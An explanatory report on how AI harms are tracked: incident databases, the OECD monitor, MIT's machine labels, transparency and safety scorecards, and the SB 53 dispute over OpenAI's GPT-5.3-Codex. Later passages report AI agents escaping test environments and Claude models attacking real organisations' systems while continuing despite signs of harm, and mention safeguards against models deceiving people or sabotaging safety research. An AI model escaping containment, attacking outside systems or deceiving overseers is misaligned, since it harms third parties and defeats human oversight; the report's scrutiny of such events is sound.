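| A paper shows that a type of model is open to attack | Attackers use the weakness against a real target and cause harm |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | Someone acts on the answer and suffers for it |

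The editors also leave out benchmark failures, forecasts and general criticism of a product. They can save a source about a hazard as an "issue", which does not count as an incident. But the threshold for harm is low, so an unjustified account suspension can qualify.

Under these rules, the database records the consequences of errors rather than the errors themselves. A model could begin to invent twice as many legal citations without adding any incidents, provided lawyers caught all of them. Careless lawyers could also add many incidents even if the model stayed the same.

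### One court filing, step by step

On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors. The database lists it as Incident 1558, and Atherton and McGregor use the case as an example in several parts of their guide.

The event is specific because the firm filed a document in a named case, In re Prince Global Holdings Limited. An editor can establish that AI was involved without knowing which product the firm used. The motion would probably not have contained those errors without AI, so it passes the but-for test. The event harmed the parties to the case, who had to deal with a defective document. The evidence is adequate because court papers give the filing date and describe the errors.

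The editor then fills in the record. The incident date is April 9, because the date of the event takes priority over the date of any later lawsuit or news story. The editor lists Sullivan & Cromwell as the deployer, along with the general label "law firms", which lets researchers find similar cases. If no source names the developer, the editor enters no company name for it. Atherton and McGregor warn against guessing the developer from a law firm's client list. In the title, the editor writes that the firm "reportedly" filed the motion, following the database's rules on cautious wording.

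If the court later punished the firm, the editor would add the punishment to Incident 1558. There would normally have been no incident if a colleague had found the errors on April 8.

The finished record is good evidence that AI-generated errors reached a court and of who filed them, but poor evidence about any particular model. A record may name a product such as ChatGPT, but Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to assume that the product was technically the same in 2022 and 2026.

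Other cases are much harder to fit into one record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm began to play a part. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

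Such decisions make the total hard to interpret, since each incident adds one to the count regardless of how many people it affects. Incident 1585 concerns more than 8,000 users whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake, while Incident 1482 concerns one man in Washington state who faced a $13,000 extortion attempt with a fake recording of his daughter's voice.

### The OECD's automated monitor

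The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models for the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. Its monitor relies on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps it introduced in November 2024:

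1. The monitor retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, based on a summary.
3. The models then classify each article in the same way. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the event takes the most common label among them.
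4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the type of harm.
5. The program finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database also counts near harm as an incident, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out.

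The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does not always follow the OECD's own definition of an incident. On December 5, 2026, it listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped the 81-year-old target from losing any money. The model's explanation, which the monitor displays under the entry, described the harm as "narrowly averted" but still called the event an incident. The OECD deserves credit for publishing these explanations, because they let readers find such mistakes.

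Many of the monitor's hazards are news stories about concern over AI. Of 17 entries dated December 4 and 5, 11 were hazards. They included a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress, Tesla's plan for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027 and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up to protect encryption. The AI Incident Database would probably not have counted any of the three as incidents. Two of the 11 hazards described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, a duplication that the last step should have caught.

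Long-running stories are also likely to produce duplicates, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A crash, the resulting lawsuit and the verdict could therefore produce three entries, where the AI Incident Database would have one incident with three reports.

In early December the monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July. Much of that gap comes from the hazards, the duplicates and the automated search, so it does not mean the OECD has found 12 times as much harm. The monitor is much faster and probably covers more countries; the 17 entries included events in Hungary, Brazil, Vietnam and South Korea. The OECD does not verify the news stories.

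The OECD also compares its incident count with the total volume of AI news. In January, OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. By December, the OECD reported on its website that the share had fallen. Dividing by AI news is a sensible way to allow for the growing attention to AI, but it does not give a rate of harm. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

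### MIT's machine-made labels

Researchers need consistent labels to find out what kinds of harm the AI Incident Database contains. The database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to every incident. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had labels from a scheme for types of harm, and 188 had labels from one for technical causes.

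*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented a tool that uses a language model to classify incidents, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker labels the database's incidents this way. The tracker rates how serious the harm was and assigns a risk level under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It also classifies the cause and places each incident in one of seven risk domains and 24 subdomains. The tracker adds no incidents of its own, so anything missing from the original database is also missing from MIT's charts.

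MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether the labels are reliable. Two experts separately classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then settled their differences and agreed on a final set of labels. The researchers gave the same incidents to eight language models and compared the models' labels with the experts' final set.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for the seriousness of harm and 0.56 for the EU risk level, compared with 0.70 for the two experts who scored posts for the Loss of Control Observatory.

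With the original instructions, several models agreed with the final labels on seriousness, cause and domain at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. On subdomains, the models that fell short of that level missed it by about one incident. Agreement was weak on the EU risk level, where four of the eight models had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the final labels less often than expected by chance.

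To fix this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement in all five classifications. When it classified the same incident repeatedly, it gave the same answer 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

This result is encouraging but weak, partly because it rests on only ten incidents. If a model gets the right domain for 7 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. The researchers also tested the clearer instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to develop them, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT acknowledges this and plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

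The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because they are compared with the label two experts agreed on, while each expert is compared with the other's first answer. The agreed label is probably more accurate, since experts who discuss a case should correct some of each other's mistakes. A third expert, working alone, would provide a fairer benchmark.

Experts who read the same reports often disagree about how serious the harm was, so a small change in the tracker's average severity from one year to the next means little, whichever model produces the charts. The risk domains are probably more reliable, for instance for judging whether a batch contains more fraud or more discrimination.

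### Why the number of new records is not a rate of harm

The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. These dates are when editors created the records, and many of the events are much older, so the 36% increase in the last period does not necessarily mean that harm rose.

Atherton, who edits the database, publishes a list of each batch with the incident dates. Of the 122 records numbered 1471 to 1592, all added between May and July, 78 describe events from before May, 41 describe events from that quarter, and three have no date in the list. About two-thirds of these records therefore provide no information about harm in those three months. The November to January batch included a political deepfake from the 2020 election in Delhi.

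The editors' choice of where to search also affects the count. From February to April, Atherton searched news sources and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. In the following quarter, reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search back through the local press. Of the 25 new records about political manipulation that quarter, 14 concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people.

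These searches make the archive more complete by adding cases that the international press ignored, but they also make the database less reliable for tracking change over time. Deepfake incidents can appear to surge in a country because an editor has started reading its newspapers. Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

Sorting incidents by event date would solve only part of the problem. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving car incidents in the database. A chart by event date will therefore tend to show a fall in the most recent months because many reports have yet to arrive.

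Even a complete, up-to-date list would lack a denominator, as the Observatory's does. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes the same point about raw counts from any source, including the OECD's monitor. Self-driving cars are a rare exception because companies that test them on public roads in California must report collisions to the state, which also has figures for the miles driven. Researchers can therefore calculate collisions per mile.

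Abraham and colleagues used the California figures to check what they could learn from the news-based records. They corrected the records for reporting delays and miles driven and considered the effect of bursts of media attention, but still concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the risk. They suggest that expert panels use the data to place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". This is less ambitious than estimating a precise rate, but it suits the evidence better.

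How journalists choose stories adds a bias that correcting for volume cannot remove. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built from news favour events that are novel, emotional or deadly, and miss technical failures that cause no visible harm. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. So a company with many incidents is not necessarily more dangerous than one with few, because it may have more products, more users or more journalists watching it.

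Readers still treat the database's summaries as measurements. In February 2026, Atherton reviewed the 108 newest records in a blog post, under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian cited a "study" as finding that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The post was good evidence that such scams had appeared in many countries, but Atherton had not estimated how common they were.

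### What news reports leave out

McGregor wanted engineers to use the database to avoid repeating each other's mistakes. Critics reply that journalists seldom find out what went wrong inside a system. A story about a wrongful arrest may name the police force and the software company but leave out the quality of the photograph, the match threshold and the instructions to officers. An engineer would need those details to prevent a similar error.

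The critics are largely right, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts their argument. As an example of what better evidence allows, it describes how a researcher identified 24 sources of risk behind the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. He could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports, which do not exist for most incidents in the database.

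In 2023, the database's editors began tagging responses from the companies involved to try to fill the gap. In March 2025, the database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, and Richards and colleagues found that 163 of the reports were tagged as responses. Only 5 of these were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and none gave enough technical detail to be useful. Most of the others recorded what victims, politicians and other outsiders had said, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist.

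Richards and colleagues argue that news stories are valuable because they show who demanded action after an incident, whom they blamed and what the accused did about it. The database can therefore show how a society assigns responsibility for harm from AI, even where it cannot explain the technical fault.

Their best example is a 2023 case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police recovered no images, so the reports contain almost no technical information. But they describe in detail how parents organised, what the school said it could do about events outside term time, and how state and federal lawmakers took up the issue. Someone drafting a law on deepfakes could learn a lot from them.

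They claim more broadly that knowing who was responsible for an incident does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with tagged responses.

The first of these gaps is only about six incidents and could be due to chance. The second is too large to be chance, but nobody knew who was responsible for the anonymous deepfakes, so the responses came from victims, schools and lawmakers and show public anger more than accountability. The tagging may also favour recent types of incident, because it started only in 2023.

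The case studies are more convincing than these percentages. Richards and colleagues compare two incidents that involved Microsoft. The company published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public in 2016, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but researchers could use more of the database to test whether companies respond differently when the harmed party is an organisation rather than the public.

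### Why companies and governments have not filled the gap

McGregor expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the contents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped.

McGregor blames the companies' reluctance on the law. To win damages, a plaintiff has to show that harm occurred. A court can order the company to hand over its internal documents, and a frank record of the incident would help the plaintiff show that harm. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have the strongest reason not to write it down. McGregor believes this legal risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

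Companies keep related records, such as bug reports and user complaints, which don't use the words "harm" and "incident". These records could be very useful to outside researchers, but they are seldom public.

In McGregor's view, a public list of harms from AI products meets more political resistance than the reports of software security flaws that governments have long collected. Companies accept the reporting of security flaws because everyone benefits when a flaw is fixed, whereas a list of AI harms would help people sue powerful companies. The EU and California require reports only of the most serious cases. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and begin to set up federal reporting.

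McGregor's explanation is plausible, and he has spent years asking companies and governments for data. But he offers no direct evidence of companies' motives, and they may instead want to avoid bad publicity. Liability also cannot fully explain why AI differs from aviation, because airlines face lawsuits too. Richards and colleagues point to the specialist teams, lacking in AI, that investigate air accidents and publish their findings.

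Some companies do disclose incidents, but the consequences may discourage others from doing so. According to an OECD monitor entry from December 4, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations' computers. The European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where agreement is easiest, and broaden the collection later. He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This practice could make products safer, but the public database would still depend on journalists as much as it does now.

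## Scorecards and release trackers built from company documents

Companies seldom publish records of their failures, but they publish many other documents about their models, and scorecards and release trackers work from these. A new model usually comes with a system card or model card, which describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. Many developers also have a safety framework, a plan for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous.

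### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers in the United States have run since 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their main models. It has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use afterwards.

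The latest edition came out in December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they produced it:

1. They revised the indicators and had outside reviewers comment on them.
2. They asked 23 companies to answer all 100 questions about their main model as of May 2025. Seven did.
3. They wrote the answers themselves for six more companies that they considered too important to leave out, using websites, model cards, code repositories and papers. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources, and the researchers checked what it found.
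4. Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 answers, then discussed any disagreements.
5. They sent each company its scores with the reasons. The company had a week to reply, and could correct a mistake or disclose something new.
6. They added up the points.

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of answers. Companies had about 31 points on average at that stage, and two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.75, far higher than the 0.31 for MIT's experts who rated the seriousness of AI incidents, which is harder to judge than whether a document contains a certain fact.

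The companies' replies affected the results more than the scorers' disagreements did. The replies raised the average score by 9.71 points, about a quarter of the final average, and raised AI21 Labs' score by 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much time its staff spend on the Index.

A company's score also depends on who wrote the answers. The seven companies that answered for themselves averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. These six do seem more secretive, averaging 3.5 points against the others' 4.6 on six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the model's weights are available. But that gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so the companies that answered for themselves probably gained many points by disclosing facts that no search would have found.

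### One indicator, from question to point

The first indicator covers how the developer acquires its training data. The scoring note lists six methods: using public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the developer's own products, licensing data, paying people to create it, and generating it with models. It also includes a category for anything else. To earn the point, a developer has to make clear which methods it uses.

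In the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, which hosts the Index, IBM named four methods of obtaining data: public datasets, crawling, licensing and generation by models. IBM received the point for this answer.

OpenAI answered with a sentence from the system card for its o3 model, which said the training data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers had provided or generated. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this answer no point, judging that it left the exact methods unclear.

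The decision was close but reasonable. OpenAI's answer touches on most of the listed methods, but "publicly available" could mean ready-made datasets, data the company crawled itself, or both. And because OpenAI wrote that the data "included" these sources, readers cannot tell whether it also used text written by other models. The indicator is yes-or-no, so OpenAI got the same zero here as on the next question, where it disclosed nothing.

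A company can also earn points by saying it does not do something. IBM said it does not train on customers' prompts and that it acquired no new data made by people. IBM earned five points for these two statements, because they also answered the questions about notice to users, instructions to data workers and the workers' pay. Clear statements of this kind are useful, but they are much easier to write than an account of thousands of contractors in several countries.

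Readers can check some answers for consistency. IBM estimated that training its model took 5.66 × 10²³ calculations, based on 832,102 hours of chip time at 6.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations an hour. The multiplication is right, but outsiders cannot check the hours. IBM's answer also covers Granite 3.0, although the Index lists the model as Granite 3.3.

### What the December 2025 edition found

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by the business software company Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The median was 35, below the average because the three leaders pull the average up. The average in 2024 was 58, but only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing.

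Disclosure varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing power and environmental cost of training | 26% |
| Impact, such as who uses the model | 29% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
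| Safeguards and guidance for customers | 75% |

Eight companies earned none of the five points for disclosing properties of their training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing it. Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training.

Some of these gaps make other trackers' work harder. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a high benchmark score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen. No company published detailed usage figures for its main model either, and the Loss of Control Observatory and the incident databases need those figures to turn their counts into rates.

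Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* reviews how 13 organisations document their models' impacts and warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. If so, companies could tell governments more without making the public documents that trackers use any more informative.

IBM may have scored well for commercial reasons. The four companies that mainly sell to businesses averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they have reason to ask how the developer made it. IBM may also have less to protect. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could reveal its methods to competitors. That is probably a smaller worry for IBM, which put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million.

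The scores are also getting old. The edition covered OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced several times.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses how well companies manage risk, which requires more judgement. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains.

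Seven experts then graded the companies in each domain from A to F. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed.

The table compares the two indexes. It leaves out five companies that only the Transparency Index scored, including IBM.

| Company | Transparency Index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) |
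|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 41 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 (F) |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with DeepSeek as the main exception. Among the eight companies that appear in both, it ranks fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. DeepSeek earns points on the Transparency Index for publishing its model's weights and much about how it trained the model, but its lack of a published safety framework lowers its safety score.

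The Institute's letter grades make the differences between companies look larger than the numerical scores do. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. If all seven experts graded both companies, either company's letter would have changed if one expert had graded it a step higher throughout. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one expert was unusually harsh.

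The panel also includes campaigners. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. In February, Encode's general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's account of its compliance with California law. That does not make Revanur's grades wrong, but publishing each expert's grades would let readers judge for themselves.

The index rates companies' risk management in its Safety Frameworks domain. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The other five got a D or worse, including DeepSeek and Mistral, which failed. The Institute reports that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who can stop a release. At OpenAI, for instance, executives can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

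Seven companies earned the Transparency Index's point for publishing risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would add safeguards or hold back a model. A vague threshold can earn that point as easily as a precise one. Expert judgement is valuable here because an expert can mark the vague threshold down. But readers can't trace an expert's C+ to a company's words and a stated reason, as they can with each point on the Transparency Index.

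### How weights can change a ranking

Any total score depends on how much weight each part gets. The example below takes grades for xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai in three of the AI Safety Index's domains from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary and converts them to numbers. The last column weights Current Harms at 20% and the other two domains at 40% each.

| | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Equal weights | 20/40/40 |
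|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 1.7 (C−) | 0 (F) | 0.7 (D−) | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 0 (F) | 0.7 (D−) | 1.0 (D) | 0.57 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, Z.ai is clearly ahead. With the other weights, Z.ai's score is 0.2 × 1.7 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.62, which puts it behind xAI. If the other two domains share the remaining weight equally, xAI leads when Current Harms counts for less than about 23%. Neither choice of weights is a mistake, since someone who cares most about harm to today's users would choose weights like the first set, while someone more worried about future catastrophes might prefer the second.

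The Transparency Index gives every indicator one point, but subjects with more indicators still count for more. Computing power has nine indicators and risks have five. OpenAI scored 35 points to DeepSeek's 32, although DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for computing power and OpenAI earned none. If those nine indicators counted double, DeepSeek would lead by 36 to 35.

A scorecard should therefore publish the score for each part as well as the total, as both of these do. Readers can then apply their own weights, and a ranking that stays the same under several reasonable choices deserves more trust. Anthropic, for example, would rank above xAI under any choice of weights, because it has the higher grade in all six domains.

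### Missing documents and silent edits

Scorecards come out once or twice a year, and companies can release several models in between. The AI Safety Index's July edition could not cover GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September. Release trackers record new models as they come out.

Some trackers mainly list new models. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of models with estimates of the computing power used to train them. Wan and colleagues used it to show that the developers of the most compute-intensive models are the most secretive about computing power.

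Other trackers look for documents that should have come with a model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025, and that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 late. To show that a document was late, a tracker needs the dates of the release and the document. To call the delay a broken promise, it also needs the company's earlier commitment to publish by a certain time.

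Showing that a document does not exist is harder than showing that it does. For the Transparency Index, the AI agent found information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. Since experts who spend weeks on a search can overlook that much, a tracker should ask the company before reporting that a document is missing, and should describe it as "not found" until the company replies.

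Companies can also change a policy without announcing it. A tracker can detect this by saving a copy of the page at regular intervals and comparing each copy with the previous one. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* did this twice a day for 141 documents from 48 AI services. A law clinic at the French university Sciences Po started the collection in September 2023 to study the effects of new regulation, and volunteers later took it over.

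Saved copies are excellent evidence of what a company changed and roughly when, but they cannot show why it made the edit or whether its practice changed too. They also capture only the version the site served to the computer that saved them. The collection used a server in London, so it could have missed wording shown only to readers elsewhere. It lists December 1, 2025, as its last day of tracking, and unannounced edits made since then will be hard to reconstruct unless someone else saved the pages.

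Some important changes are public but easy to overlook in a long document. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the new wording makes a pause depend on what competitors do. A tracker that saved the earlier versions can show readers which words changed.

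### The Midas Project and SB 53

The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, compares what AI companies do with what they have promised. It calls itself a watchdog and campaigns against corner-cutting, so it is an advocate as well as an observer. OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025.

Its best-known allegation concerns SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Breaking those commitments used to be only embarrassing, but can now lead to a fine. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

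OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) treats the model as having High capability in biology but not in AI self-improvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was also the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

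OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches High in cybersecurity, meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards are required only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

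The two sides disagree first about what the framework requires. If it requires the safeguards for every model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI broke its own rule. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. This is a strong point, because the framework would hardly constrain OpenAI if the company could wait until each release to interpret its rules.

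If OpenAI's reading is right, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says its tests found none and its experts agreed, but it admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's finding, but even the best model available could fall short of OpenAI's threshold. Outsiders would need to see the test results and the threshold to settle the matter.

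The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI released the model without the disputed safeguards, since OpenAI's defense was that they were not required. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. In February, the California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing such laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. There is no known public ruling on the allegation.

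The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published some material on the subject. Its *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, explains why the company considered Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High, and describes safeguards and monitoring.

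This claim should be easier to resolve than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because checking whether a promised document is public doesn't require measuring a model's autonomy. The parties could still disagree about what OpenAI had promised, when the document was due and whether one with another title fulfils the promise.

### What documents can show about conduct

The main limit of all these trackers is that they record what companies say about their models rather than how the models behave. A company can earn a transparency point for publishing a risk test even if its model performed very poorly on it. IBM's score of 95 and xAI's score of 14 are therefore not evidence of how safe Granite and Grok are.

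The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring behaviour because it includes benchmark results, but it mostly covers policies and governance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly tells business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The index describes companies' stated commitments as an unreliable guide to what they do.

Outsiders can seldom check what the documents say. Four of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index tested their model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only IBM also supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests.

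A company's silence is also hard to interpret. Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would take safety measures, including protecting their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected the weights, according to a study that Wan and colleagues cite. Some of them may still have had excellent security.

Defenders of document-based tracking can argue, largely correctly, that it tests a company's conduct by comparing promises with actions, such as whether the company published a model card on time or added a safeguard before a release. These comparisons don't measure the model's behavior. A model can behave badly even when its developer has kept every promise, and not every broken promise harms users.

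The test also works best when the promised action is public, such as posting a report on a website, because anyone can check whether it happened. The Midas Project had to rely on OpenAI's own account to find out whether a safeguard was running inside the company. If that account had wrongly said that the safeguard was in place, comparing documents would not have revealed the error.

A law that enforces promises can still miss serious events. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments, but none of these escapes triggered SB 53. The public learned of OpenAI's case because the company chose to reveal it.

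A tracker that only counts broken promises also favours companies that promise little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. A company can therefore lower its risk of a violation by writing a weaker plan. The AI Safety Index recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework. Until Mistral does, trackers will find fewer broken promises there than at OpenAI, although the index ranks OpenAI second and Mistral last. Trackers need to rate the promises as well as check whether companies keep them.

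## What outsiders cannot see

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on test results that only OpenAI held. Trackers of every kind face similar gaps, and the missing data determine what a tracker cannot claim.

### What companies withhold

Without usage totals, trackers such as the Loss of Control Observatory cannot turn incident counts into rates. EU law requires large online services to publish one such total, their number of monthly active users in the EU. ChatGPT's reported total was 159 million for the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. But someone who asked for one recipe adds as much to that total as a developer who ran agents all month. The number of agent sessions would be more useful, but companies do not publish it.

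A tracker would need conversation logs to measure how common a behaviour is in ordinary use. Anyone can ask a chatbot 500 questions about voting and count the wrong answers, but that count doesn't show how many people ask about voting or how they word their questions.

Where an endpoint returns log probabilities, a tracker can detect a change in a model at little expense. To explain the change, it needs version histories and system prompts that show what the company altered at the time. Some companies announce changes to their models, but Metaxa and Engler describe an "inconsistent culture" of disclosing changes to system prompts.

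A model's written reasoning can help explain what it did. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during security tests, apparently because they mistook the systems for part of a simulation; their reasoning described the systems as simulated. OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of the reasoning at most, and even the full text can mislead.

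In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from different points in the log, editing the evidence so that a simulation looked less likely. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. Outsiders could not have run this check with only a summary of the reasoning.

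Personalised settings affect what users receive. A tracker's operators can create test accounts with different histories, but they don't know how many users resemble each one. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline to 2% of new accounts and 10% of accounts with long histories. If a fifth of users have long histories, the overall error rate is 3.6%. If four-fifths do, it is 8.4%.

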